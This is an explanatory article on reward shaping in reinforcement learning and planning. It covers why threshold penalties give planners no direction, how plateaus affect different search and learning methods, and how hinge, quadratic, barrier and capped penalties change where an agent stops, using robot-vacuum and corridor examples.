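# Shaping reward and utility functions so that penalties point toward the goal

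## What are rewards, penalties and gradients?

Reward shaping adds terms to an artificial agent's reward so that the agent learns good behavior sooner. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* traces the technique to animal training and describes it as a supplement to the natural reward of a problem, such as the win or loss in a game or the profit in a financial task. The added terms may be bonuses for progress or penalties for things the designer wants to avoid. Penalties often apply only beyond some limit. Such a penalty marks what is unacceptable, but it may give the agent no way to tell a slightly better plan from a slightly worse one.

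An agent can fail to head for its goal because it doesn't look enough steps ahead to reach it, even though its utility function favours the goal. It can also fail because its utility function doesn't favour the goal, in which case looking further ahead won't help. Telling these cases apart requires some terms from reinforcement learning and planning.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner starts against the wall at one end of a corridor, five moves from its charging dock at the other end. The corridor is a row of cells, and at each step the robot rolls one cell toward the dock or one cell away from it. If it is against the wall, a move away from the dock leaves it where it was. The move that brings it onto the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0.

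The standard terms apply to this robot as follows:

- The state is a description of the situation, complete enough to settle what can happen next. Here it is the number of moves to the dock.
- An action is one of the choices open in a state: toward the dock, or away.
- A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. "Always roll toward the dock" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every step".
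- The reward is the number that arrives after each action.
- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a delay costs. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much.
- The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from now on: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ = 0.9, a robot that rolls straight to the dock earns its 1 on the fifth move, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.
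- The value function gives each state the return to expect from there under some policy.
- A utility function gives a number to each outcome, or to each whole course of events, with higher numbers for the preferred ones.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, set out the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and the discount factor γ. The word "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The worth of an action is then

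Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V is the value function. In words: the reward at once, plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possibilities. If V is the value function of the best policy, an agent acts optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

A designer writes down a reward function or a utility function, and the value function follows from it, the way the world works and a policy. The return is a special form of utility function that scores a course of events by adding up the discounted rewards from each step. In general, a utility function need not break up into steps, and may depend only on the final state.

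For the robot, with γ = 0.9 and the policy of rolling straight to the dock, reward and value look like this:

| Moves from the dock | Reward for one move toward it | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.66 |

The value rises all the way along the corridor, even though the reward is flat over most of it. Much of the difficulty in the subject comes from this difference between the two columns, because the designer supplies only the reward and the agent has to work out the value.

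### Planners and learners

A planner has a model of the world and searches through it before acting, while a reinforcement learner starts without one and improves by trial. *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010) treats finding a policy as planning when the transition probabilities and reward function are known, and as reinforcement learning when they are not. An agent can also combine the two by estimating a model from experience and then planning with it, which the paper calls model-based reinforcement learning. Model-free methods estimate values or a policy directly.

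The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that a planner evaluates. Suppose the robot plans with a horizon of three. There are eight possible sequences of three moves, and from five moves away none of them reaches the dock, so all eight score 0. With a horizon of five there are 32 sequences, and exactly one earns the reward. The longer horizon solves the problem because the reward function already gave a reward for docking. If the designer had forgotten to include that reward, a horizon of five thousand would do no better than a horizon of three.

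Discounting affects a distant reward less severely than a short horizon does. With γ = 0.5, the value of standing five moves from the dock falls to about 0.06, but it stays above zero, and a planner that looks far enough ahead will still choose the dock. A horizon of three removes the reward from the calculation. "Horizon" can also refer to the length of the task. Lu and colleagues distinguish episodic tasks, which stop at a terminal state, from infinite-horizon tasks, which run without end. A planner with a horizon of three can be used on either kind of task.

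A model-free learner meets a similar difficulty in another form. One common method, SARSA, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and corrects an entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first run that ends at the dock changes only the entry for the last move, from 0 to 0.5. If the second run goes straight to the dock, the entry for the second-to-last move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, about 0.23. Each further direct run extends the updates one cell further back, so the robot needs five successful runs to change the estimate at its starting point.

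It also has to succeed by luck the first time. A robot that chooses its direction along a corridor by coin toss at every step needs 30 moves on average to reach a dock five cells away, but 2,550 to reach one fifty cells away. A corridor is an easy case because it has only one dimension.

### Two senses of "gradient"

In calculus, a gradient is a derivative, the rate at which a score changes as an adjustable number changes, or the list of such rates when there are many numbers. Suppose the robot's policy has one adjustable number p, the probability of rolling toward the dock, and every run stops after five moves. The robot earns a reward only if all five moves are toward the dock, so the expected return is about 0.66p⁵ and its derivative is about 3.3p⁴, or roughly 0.2 at p = 0.5. The derivative is positive, so a small increase in p raises the expected return. Gradient ascent repeatedly computes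 the derivative and shifts the number a little in the direction of improvement. Training a neural network works the same way, with a very large number of adjustable numbers.

A learner does not have the formula, though, so it has to estimate the derivative from sample runs. Policy-gradient methods do this by making the actions in high-scoring runs more probable, in proportion to the score. At p = 0.5, only one run in 32 reaches the dock. If every run in a batch returns 0, the policy does not change, even though the true gradient is not zero.

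In problems with discrete options, "gradient" has another sense, the difference in score between neighbours. Two plans are neighbours if they differ in one action, and two states are neighbours if one action leads from one to the other. A hill-climbing planner starts from some plan, scores its neighbours, moves to the best of them and repeats. For example, a five-move plan with one move in the wrong direction scores 0, but correcting that move gives a plan that scores 0.66, so the planner moves to it. If a plan has two wrong moves, it and all its neighbours score 0, so the planner stops there. A region of equal scores like this is called a plateau.

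Most practical optimisers depend on one kind of gradient or the other because the alternative is to check every possibility. Two actions at each of fifty steps give about 10¹⁵ plans. Some methods do check everything, but more efficiently. Value iteration, a classic planning algorithm, repeatedly recomputes the value of every state until the values settle, and in the corridor five sweeps are enough. It needs no hint of direction, but it has to visit every state, and a robot with cameras and joints has far too many. Evolutionary search and similar methods use no derivatives, but they still work by keeping the candidates that score higher than the rest, so they can't choose between candidates with equal scores.

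The values of neighbouring states in the table differ by between 0.07 and 0.1, so a planner that had those values would need to look only one step ahead. Potential-based shaping is meant to supply such values in advance by adding a reward equal to the discounted change in an estimate of closeness to the goal.

### Penalties, thresholds and sparse rewards

A penalty is a term that lowers a reward or a utility. The designer of the vacuum cleaner might subtract a little for each unit of electricity it uses, or a lot for each collision with the furniture.

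A threshold penalty is zero until some quantity crosses a limit. For instance, the designer might apply a penalty only when the battery falls below 20 per cent charge. Plans that would leave the battery at 90, 60 or 25 per cent would then all have a penalty of zero.

A sparse reward is zero except at rare events. The reward for docking is sparse, and so is the reward in Lu and colleagues' soccer example, where the player receives credit or punishment only after a goal. A goal follows a long string of passes and runs, and the learner has to work out which of them deserved the credit or punishment. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Reward shaping addresses it by adding terms that give the learner feedback before the rare event occurs.

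### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner coined the term "shaping" for training an animal by rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to what the trainer wants. His 1938 book, *The Behavior of Organisms*, already described building up a response by this kind of successive approximation, but at that time his apparatus delivered the rewards. *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004) reports that Skinner first shaped an animal by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, where he and two students were teaching a pigeon to bowl a small wooden ball with its beak. The word first appeared in print in 1951, in a short magazine article, according to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*.

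That article, Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, includes instructions for teaching a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. A trainer who rewarded only the final touch might wait all day for it, which is the problem with a sparse reward. Skinner's trainer first gives the dog food for any movement, then only for turning toward the cupboard, then for moving nearer, and then for bringing its nose close to the handle. Skinner estimated that the whole lesson takes about five minutes. He also warned that if the trainer withholds the reward for too long at one stage, the dog may lose what it has learned so far, and the trainer will have to go back and reteach it.

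His next exercise closely resembles the problem of thresholds. To make the dog hold its head high, the trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. The dog gets no reward below the line, whether its head is an inch short or a foot short. The method works because the first line is low enough for the dog to reach through random movements, and because the trainer raises it a little each time the dog starts clearing it regularly. If the line started at its final height, the dog would get no rewards to learn from.

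Peterson doubts that Skinner had ever trained a dog in this way when he wrote the article. *Look* magazine also had doubts and sent a reporter with a Dalmatian to ask Skinner to make it run up a wall. Skinner managed it in twenty minutes. Peterson attributes this partly to luck, since Dalmatians jump anyway and the stripes Skinner had taped to the wall to guide his own eye probably gave the dog something to jump at. People can also use the method without meaning to. Skinner describes a busy mother who answers her child only when the child raises its voice, gets used to the new level, and so trains the child to be louder still.

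Robot researchers took up the idea, and the word, in the 1990s. Lu and colleagues list the early cases, beginning with Gullapalli and Barto, who in 1992 used shaping to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard. In *Robot shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti trained simulated and real robots, and got the best results when the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour to be learned.

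Maja Mataric's work is the closest to this subject. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), she had four wheeled robots learn to forage by finding pucks and bringing them home. Each robot had to learn when to switch between five ready-made behaviours (avoiding, dispersing, searching, homing and resting) from four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it was holding a puck. She added "progress estimators", functions that give positive or negative reinforcement according to measurable progress toward a particular goal. She compared three schemes over twenty trials: rewards for several goals plus progress estimators, the same rewards without the estimators, and standard Q-learning with a reward only when a puck was dropped at home. Mataric concluded that the first scheme, which builds the designer's knowledge into the reward, speeds up learning. She observed that ordinary immediate reinforcement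 is a weak form of the error signal engineers use in control, because it keeps only the sign of the error and not its size.

Skinner's trainer watches the dog and changes what it must do to earn a reward. In most reward shaping, the designer writes a formula beforehand, and no one is watching to notice if the learner starts doing something else. At every step the learner receives r + F, where r comes from the environment and F, as Grześ and Kudenko put it, is extra information from the designer.

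## Why can a planner get no direction from a penalty that starts at a threshold?

The designer's extra term F is often a penalty, which can guide the robot only if it differs between the plans the robot compares. Suppose the vacuum cleaner starts ten cells from its dock, in a corridor that extends far behind it, and let d be its distance from the dock. Each move still takes it one cell closer or one cell farther away, but docking now earns no reward, so only the penalty can guide it to the dock. For each plan of H moves, the planner adds up the undiscounted penalties for the H cells the robot would occupy and chooses the plan with the highest total.

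### Four penalties in one corridor

The table gives four penalties at various distances. The last column shows the shortest horizon at which the planner, starting from d = 10, prefers to approach the dock.

| Penalty | d = 13 | d = 12 | d = 10 | d = 8 | d = 7 | d = 3 | d = 2 | d = 0 | Horizon needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 2: −1 while d exceeds 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
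| Step at 12: −1 only if d exceeds 12 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none is enough |
| Hinge: −max(0, d − 2) | −11 | −10 | −8 | −6 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clipped linear: −min(d, 8)/8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.88 | −0.38 | −0.25 | 0 | 3 |

With the step at 2, seven moves bring the robot no closer than d = 3, so all 128 plans of seven moves score −7. Of the 256 plans of eight moves, the one that heads straight for the dock reaches d = 2 on its last move and scores −7, and the other 255 score −8.

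With the step at 12, every plan that stays within twelve cells of the dock scores 0, the best possible score. A planner with a horizon of three will avoid moving away three times in a row. But driving to the dock scores 0, and so does pacing between d = 10 and d = 11, however long the horizon.

The hinge penalty gives the planner a direction from the first move, because one move toward the dock changes the penalty from −8 to −7 and one move away changes it to −9. The penalty is zero once the robot is within d = 2, so the robot can wander there without being penalized, as it can with the step at 2. The designer therefore needs another term to guide it through the last two cells.

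The clipped linear penalty shrinks with each move toward the dock, but only from d = 8 inward. Clipping keeps the penalty from growing without limit, but it also fixes its value at −1 at every greater distance. From d = 10, the first two moves toward the dock therefore gain nothing, and the third gains an eighth of a point. From d = 50, the planner would need a horizon of 43 moves to find any gain.

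On a plateau, small terms that the designer hardly thought about can decide what the robot does. Suppose the robot may also stand still, and each move adds a penalty of 0.01 for electricity. With the step at 2 and a horizon of seven, the best plan is to stand still, so the robot stays at d = 10 for good. With a horizon of eight, it moves, accepting 0.08 in electricity penalties to avoid losing a full point. If the step is at 12, the robot never moves.

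### Plateau and indifference

Both step penalties are flat around d = 10, but only the step at 12 gives the robot no reason to approach the dock from there. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the step at 2 gives each state with d of 3 or more the value −10(1 − 0.9^(d−3)), which is about −5.7 at d = 11, −5.2 at d = 10 and −4.7 at d = 9. As with the earlier reward for docking, the value slopes where the penalty is flat. A planner that looks far enough ahead therefore needs no gradient in the penalty, and if it fails to approach the dock, the problem is in its search. With the step at 12, the value is 0 at every distance up to 12, so a better search won't help and the designer has to change the utility function.

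Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, analyse the same question for binary rewards, where the agent receives r_g for entering the goal and r∞ for any other move. An agent that never reaches the goal collects r∞ forever, which is worth

Q∞ = r∞ / (1 − γ).

If moves are certain and the run ends at the goal, an agent that is k moves away and goes straight there gets

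Q∞ + γ^(k−1) (r_g − Q∞).

If r_g is greater than Q∞, this number rises as k falls, and the best policy is the shortest path. If r_g is smaller than Q∞, the agent does better by staying away from the goal. Matignon and colleagues describe the resulting policy as random everywhere except for a local repulsion around the goal. If r_g equals Q∞, every action has the same value.

A designer should therefore compare the reward for reaching the goal with r∞/(1 − γ), not with r∞. Suppose the designer gives the robot 1 point for each step of cleaning and 5 points for docking. With γ = 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 10 points, so the robot will avoid the dock even though docking earns five times as many points as any other move.

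A flat region may also be where the designer wants the agent to be. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of physics simulators that compute derivatives, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) launched a simulated chain of masses and springs toward a wall at sixty different speeds and scored each run by its total contact energy. At five of the speeds, the chain didn't reach the wall in time, and the derivative of the score with respect to speed was exactly zero. Those five launches are already optimal if the task is to minimise contact energy, but if the task requires contact, an optimiser that starts at one of those speeds has no local signal to follow. Shu and colleagues point out that a better method of differentiation can't change this, because the exact derivative of a locally constant function is zero.

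### What a plateau does to each kind of planner

The horizons in the table are for a planner that checks every plan. Few planners have enough computing power to do that, and a plateau affects each of the less demanding methods differently.

#### Tree search with a limited depth

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested planners of different depths in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A simulated bird earned a reward of 1 for eating a worm at the end of one corridor, and a new worm then appeared at the end of another. The bird could see the worm from anywhere, but a planner had to search as many as eight moves ahead to find a path to it. The planner chose at random among actions with equal values.

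For each depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the internal reward that led the bird to eat the most worms. At depth 0 no reward made a difference, because the planner didn't plan. At depths of 8 or more, the plain reward for eating was optimal. At depths in between, the right internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra moves of look-ahead would have. The added term rewarded the bird for actions it had not taken recently in its present location. This made the bird search systematically instead of wandering at random, even though the term contained no information about where the worm was.

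Searching deeper is not enough if the planner's model cannot represent the way to the goal. In a second experiment, the bird could see the worm only when they were on the same cell, and its model treated what it could see as the complete state. With unlimited depth and the plain reward, the planning bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 eaten by a bird that moved at random. With the added reward for neglected actions, the planning bird ate 0.0745 per step.

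Designers commonly handle a short horizon by scoring the states where the search stops, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) note in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. The paper reports that in many agents, a changed reward can reproduce the behaviour of any such score, but these scores cannot reproduce the behaviour of every changed reward.

#### Heuristic search

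A heuristic planner guides its search through states with an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) analyses plateaus, the regions where this estimate stays the same. An exit is a state that has the same estimate as the plateau and from which one action leads to a state with a lower estimate. The exit distance is the number of steps to the nearest exit.

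If the size of the penalty serves as the estimate, these definitions explain the horizons in the table. With the step at 2, the nearest exit from d = 10 is d = 3, seven moves away. With the clipped linear penalty, it is d = 8, two moves away. With the hinge penalty, d = 10 is itself an exit. In each of these cases the planner needs one more move to leave the plateau, so the horizon is the exit distance plus one. With the step at 12, the robot's estimate is already zero, and no exit exists.

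Hoffmann classifies a plateau with an estimate of zero as a global minimum. Normally only goal states have that estimate, so a planner that reaches one has finished. But he found that in one of his thirty benchmark domains, which involves restoring supply in a faulty electricity network, a state that is not a goal can also have an estimate of zero. A planner in such a state can be in the same position as the robot with the step at 12.

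Hoffmann's own planner, FF, escapes from plateaus by breadth-first search. It examines all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on until it finds a better one. In the corridor this takes little work, because seven steps in either direction cover only fifteen cells. In a problem with ten actions per state and no repeated states, seven steps lead to ten million states. The number of states to examine grows exponentially with the distance to the exit, but it need not grow with the size of the whole problem. Hoffmann proved that in twelve of the thirty domains, a fixed number of steps is always enough to escape, whatever the size of the task, and the planner never unknowingly enters a state from which it can't reach the goal. The proofs assume an idealised estimate, the length of the shortest plan if actions never undid anything. Computing that length takes a lot of work,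 so FF approximates it. Even so, judging by his analysis, a plateau does little harm if its exits are close.

#### Sampling plans

Some planners draw plans at random, score them and keep or combine the best. With the step at 2 and a horizon of eight, only one plan in 256 is better than the rest. A batch of 100 random plans has a 32 per cent chance of including it, and a batch of 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance. A longer horizon helps, because about 8 per cent of random twenty-move plans reach d = 2 at some point, and any of them scores higher than a plan that doesn't. If no plan in the batch reaches d = 2, all the scores are equal. With the hinge penalty, nearly every batch contains plans with different scores, and the higher-scoring ones spend more time close to the dock.

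#### Following derivatives

Suppose the robot now moves continuously, and the planner adjusts the robot's speed at each step using the derivative of the total penalty. With either step penalty, this derivative is zero for almost every plan. A longer horizon no longer helps with the step at 2. Even if a plan already ends at d = 1.5, a small change of speed leaves the number of steps beyond the limit the same, so the derivative is still zero. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022) describes the same problem in differentiable simulators, which can return zero gradients over entire regions of the space of trajectories.

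*The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2004) shows how a designer can work around this. Martin's algorithm learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away by computing how the expected reward over the next 1.53 seconds would change with each number in its policy. A bicycle covers only a few metres in that time, so a reward for arriving would be zero throughout that horizon for nearly the entire ride. Martin instead penalised the square of the angle between the bicycle's heading and the goal, plus ten times the square of its lean. The bicycle fell over if it leaned more than 12 degrees, but the penalty on lean began well before that. After 40 to 60 falls, the learner could ride without falling, and soon afterwards rode almost directly to the goal every time.

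The squared terms also simplified his mathematics. The expected value of a quadratic reward depends only on the mean and variance of the state, so the algorithm doesn't need to track every place the bicycle might be.

#### Learning by trial

How Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, behaves on a plateau depends on the values it starts with. If every estimate starts at Q_i, Matignon and colleagues show that the first update away from the goal gives

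Q_i + α(1 − γ)(Q∞ − Q_i).

If Q_i is above Q∞, each visit lowers the estimate, so actions the learner hasn't tried look better and it explores systematically. If Q_i is below Q∞, actions it has already tried look better and it keeps repeating them. If the two are equal, it moves at random.

In a maze of 20 × 20 cells with a reward only at the goal, learners with high starting values found the goal sooner in the first trials. Later they took more steps per trial, because they kept exploring. In a second test, learners had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. This was very hard with a starting value of 0 and easier with a starting value of 0.1.

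Policy-gradient learners don't keep such a table. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give a version of their update for policies with random noise w added to each action. For a single action that the policy sets directly, one sample contributes

(1/σ²) [V(w) − b] w,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, V(w) is the total cost of the run with that noise, and b is the cost of a run without noise. The learner averages many samples and moves against the result, because V is a cost. If every run costs the same, every bracket is zero, which is why a batch of equal returns leaves the policy unchanged. Language-model training can run into the same problem when all the sampled answers to a prompt earn equal rewards.

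Without the baseline b, equal costs would still average out to no change over many batches, but any single batch would push the policy in a random direction. For example, if every run had a cost of 8, each sample would contribute 8w/σ².

### How noise turns a step into a slope

The same noise can also remove a plateau. Suppose a plan would put the robot a distance x beyond a limit, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then shifts it. With a step penalty of −1, the expected penalty is minus the probability of ending up beyond the limit. This probability changes smoothly with x, and its slope is the normal density:

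(1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−x²/(2σ²)).

| Distance from the limit | Slope of the expected penalty | Chance that one sample crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40/σ | 50% |
| 1σ | 0.24/σ | 16% |
| 2σ | 0.054/σ | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.0044/σ | 0.13% |
| 4σ | 0.00013/σ | 0.003% |

At d = 10 the robot is eight cells from the step at d = 2. With noise of σ = 2 cells, that is 4σ, and only about one sample in 32,000 crosses the step. The slope is not exactly zero, but a learner with a few hundred samples will almost certainly measure zero. With σ = 8 cells, the slope is 0.03 per cell and one sample in six crosses. The slope at any given distance from the step is steepest when σ equals that distance. But with this much noise, even a plan that puts the robot exactly at the dock would leave it beyond d = 2 about 40 per cent of the time.

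Noise even gives the expected penalty a slope near the step at 12. With σ = 2 cells, the robot at d = 10 is 1σ from the limit, and the expected penalty improves by 0.12 for each cell it moves inward. If its wheels do slip, this is a good reason to keep away from the limit. However, the slope comes from the limit, not from the dock, and by d = 4 it is less than 0.0001 per cell.

How the learner estimates the slope matters too. It might add noise, compute the exact derivative for each sample and average the results. Suh and colleagues show that this fails for a step, because the derivative is zero at every sample. Since the derivatives are all the same, their spread doesn't reveal that the average is wrong. The update in the previous section compares whole scores instead, and its average is correct even when the score jumps.

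Replacing the step with a steep, narrow ramp may not solve the problem. Suh and colleagues give the example of a derivative that is 100 in one sample out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. The true average is 1, but about 90% of ten-sample batches will contain only zeros. A clipped linear penalty that slopes only over a very narrow range can mislead a learner in the same way.

Smoothing can change which plan is best as well as how easily a learner finds it. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a thrown ball has to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much spin to it as possible. Following the exact gradient moves the throw closer and closer to the bar's edge, until the ball misses. With noise, some samples miss before the planned throw does, so the best throw stays a safe distance inside the edge.

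Suh and colleagues proposed combining the two kinds of estimate, with a check on how far the derivative-based one can be trusted near a jump. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that this method needs tuning for each task and uses samples inefficiently. They got strong results on simulated robot-control tasks by weighting the estimates according to their variance at each step, without trying to detect jumps, and concluded that careful control of variance often matters more in practice. So a threshold in the physics or the score is not always the main reason a learner struggles.

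### When a step is what the designer wants

Some goals have a threshold, such as catching a flight. In *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012) plan routes with a step utility that is 1 for arriving by a deadline and 0 otherwise. Because travel times are uncertain, the expected utility of a route is the probability of arriving on time, which can differ between two routes even if both are usually late. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the trip and tracks the time already used. It compares all the options, so it needs no gradient in the utility.

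A planner can't supply preferences that its utility function lacks. On a road map of San Joaquin County, California, Ermon and colleagues gave full utility to travel times of up to 3,100 units, reduced it linearly to zero at 3,300, and banned any time of 3,843 or more. The resulting plan was much more likely to meet the deadline than one that minimised average travel time, but it also produced a cluster of arrivals around 3,800. Once a driver could no longer arrive before 3,300, all the remaining times up to the ban had the same utility, so the planner had no basis for preferring an earlier arrival.

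The ban creates another flat region. Ermon and colleagues give a plan a utility of minus infinity if it has any chance of breaking the absolute limit, so a plan that might miss the limit by a minute has the same value as one that might miss it by an hour. If no plan is certain to meet the limit, the planner has no basis for choosing the least bad one.

### A goal term that works only near the goal

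The navigation software Nav2, which runs on the Robot Operating System, shows how a designer can use a term that is flat over most of the map. Its controller scores many candidate trajectories by adding up penalties from several components called critics. The goal critic, in Nav2's *goal_critic.cpp*, adds nothing to any trajectory unless the robot is within 1.4 metres of the goal, the default setting. Within that range, it adds five times the average distance between the goal and the points on the trajectory.

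When the robot is more than 1.4 metres from the goal, the goal critic can't favour one trajectory over another, so other critics have to provide the direction. Nav2 passes every critic a path as well as the goal, so another critic can score trajectories by how well they follow the path.

The check uses the robot's present position. If the critic instead checked each trajectory separately, a candidate that stayed 1.5 metres away would get no penalty, while one that hovered just inside 1.4 metres would get a penalty of about 7. The controller would then favour staying outside. Because the present position is the same for all candidates, the term applies to all of them or to none, and near the goal the closer trajectory always gets the lower penalty from this term.

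## What does each shape of graded penalty make an agent do?

A sloped penalty gives an agent a direction, but the agent may still stop in the wrong place. The agent keeps going as long as the next step gains more than it adds in penalty, so where it stops depends on the penalty's shape.

Suppose an agent controls a quantity x, such as the speed of a delivery robot. It starts at x = 0, and the designer wants it to stop raising x at 10. The agent's score is x minus the penalty. In the table, μ sets the steepness or weight of a penalty, C is its maximum size, and k sets the sharpness of the sigmoid.

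| Shape | Penalty | Slope | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | C if x > 10, otherwise 0 | 0, apart from the jump | No direction back once the agent is past the limit |
| Linear | μx | μ everywhere | Discourages x below the limit as well |
| Hinge | μ max(0, x − 10) | 0 up to 10, then μ | Useless if μ is too small, jerky if μ is very large |
| Clipped linear (a hinge with a cap) | the hinge, but never more than C | μ from 10 to 10 + C/μ, otherwise 0 | Going further costs nothing beyond the cap |
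| Quadratic | μ max(0, x − 10)² | 2μ(x − 10) past 10 | Small overshoot, enormous slope far out |
| Sigmoid | C / (1 + e^(−k(x − 10))) | At most Ck/4, at x = 10 | Almost flat far from the limit on both sides |
| Log barrier | −μ ln(10 − x) | μ/(10 − x) | Has no value at or past the limit |

With a step penalty of 6, an agent that can reach x = 14 does best to stop at 10, because going on to 14 would earn only 8. But if it is already at 12, moving one unit forward gains a point and moving one unit back loses a point, so raising its score in small steps takes it further from 10. Under the linear penalty, each unit forward changes the score by 1 − μ. With μ = 0.9 the agent goes as far as it can, with μ = 1.1 it never leaves x = 0, and no value of μ makes it stop at 10.

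*DisCO* (2025), a method for training language models to reason, avoids this problem with a squared penalty. The designer limits how far each update may move the model from its previous version, and the penalty has no slope within that limit. An ordinary penalty on the same distance would pull on the model all the time, which, according to the paper, could harm learning.

### Exact penalties

With a hinge penalty, the agent's score changes by 1 − μ for each unit past x = 10. If μ = 2, moving from 10 to 11 lowers the score from 10 to 9, so the agent stops at 10. If μ = 0.5, the same move raises the score to 10.5, and the agent keeps going. If μ = 1, every x from 10 upward scores exactly 10, so the agent is indifferent among them. The agent stops at 10 for any μ above 1, whether it is 1.1 or 1,000.

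The critical value of 1 is what the agent would gain if the designer raised the limit by one unit, which is called the limit's Lagrange multiplier. A penalty is exact if the best solution with the penalty is also the best solution under a strict limit. A hinge is exact once its slope exceeds the multiplier. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) states this result for problems with many limits, each with its own hinge, and notes that various smooth penalties aren't exact. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version, also with finite weights, for a program that computes the values of states and actions. However, the proof covers values in a table, and the paper's analysis of its own learning algorithm doesn't rely on it.

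A quadratic penalty is not exact. Its slope at the limit is zero, so the first bit of overshoot costs almost nothing. The agent goes on until the slope of the penalty reaches 1:

2μ(x − 10) = 1, so x = 10 + 1/(2μ).

The agent stops at 11 when μ = 0.5, at 10.1 when μ = 5 and at 10.01 when μ = 50. No finite μ makes it stop at exactly 10.

The classical remedy is to solve a series of problems with growing penalties. *A penalty function method for constrained motion planning* (Ferbach and Barraquand, 1993) applies this to robot arms that have to pick up and move objects. The planner first solves an easy version in which objects can move without a robot holding them. This gives it a rough path to improve, which it would lack if it started with the strictest version. It then uses that path to start on a harder version, in which an object can move only if a robot is fairly close, and tightens the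 requirement from there. The planner solved problems with up to 12 degrees of freedom.

Any μ above the multiplier is exact, but a very large one causes trouble for an agent that follows gradients. Suppose the agent changes x by 0.1 times the slope of its score. At x = 10.05 with μ = 2, it steps back by 0.1. With μ = 100, it steps back by 9.9 and lands near zero. Noise makes this worse, because a large μ also multiplies every error in the measured excess. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses hinge penalties, keeps the factor finite because its approximation error would otherwise be out of control. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) notes that large factors can also amplify errors in the estimated gradient.

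The better shape can also depend on the problem. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a quadratic penalty in its main method, but finds the hinge easier to analyse when the limits have kinks. With either shape, a learner generally has to estimate both how far it is over the limit and how that excess changes with its policy. The paper points out that combining the two estimates can bias the gradient.

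### Penalties that act inside the limit

A log barrier pushes the agent away before it reaches the limit. If the limit is x = 10, the score x + μ ln(10 − x) is highest at x = 10 − μ, so with μ = 0.5 the agent stops at 9.5. The penalty grows without bound near 10, so an agent that moves in small enough steps never crosses. However, an agent that starts at x = 12 has no score, because 10 − x is negative and its logarithm is undefined.

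Belouadah and colleagues note this requirement for a safe start in IPO, a reinforcement-learning method built on log barriers. They compared a dozen methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. IPO ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks. A barrier keeps an agent within the limit only if the agent knows how close its cost is to the limit, and a learning agent has to estimate that cost from samples.

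A penalty can also include a bonus for staying well below the limit. The simplest version continues the hinge below 10 with a gentler slope, so the penalty becomes negative there. If the slope is 20 above the limit and 2 below it, the agent loses 1 point but gains a bonus of 2 for each unit it gives up, so it retreats to x = 0. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem in robots that become so cautious they never reach their goal.

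The paper's remedy is a bonus that levels off. Below the limit, the penalty becomes μ(e^(x − 10) − 1), which approaches −μ as x falls. The agent now stops where μe^(x − 10) = 1, at x = 10 − ln μ, which is 9.3 with μ = 2 and 7.0 with μ = 20. A steeper penalty still lowers performance somewhat, but it no longer drives the agent back to zero.

### What a cap takes away

Suppose the designer uses a hinge of slope 2 and caps it at 6. The penalty reaches the cap at x = 13:

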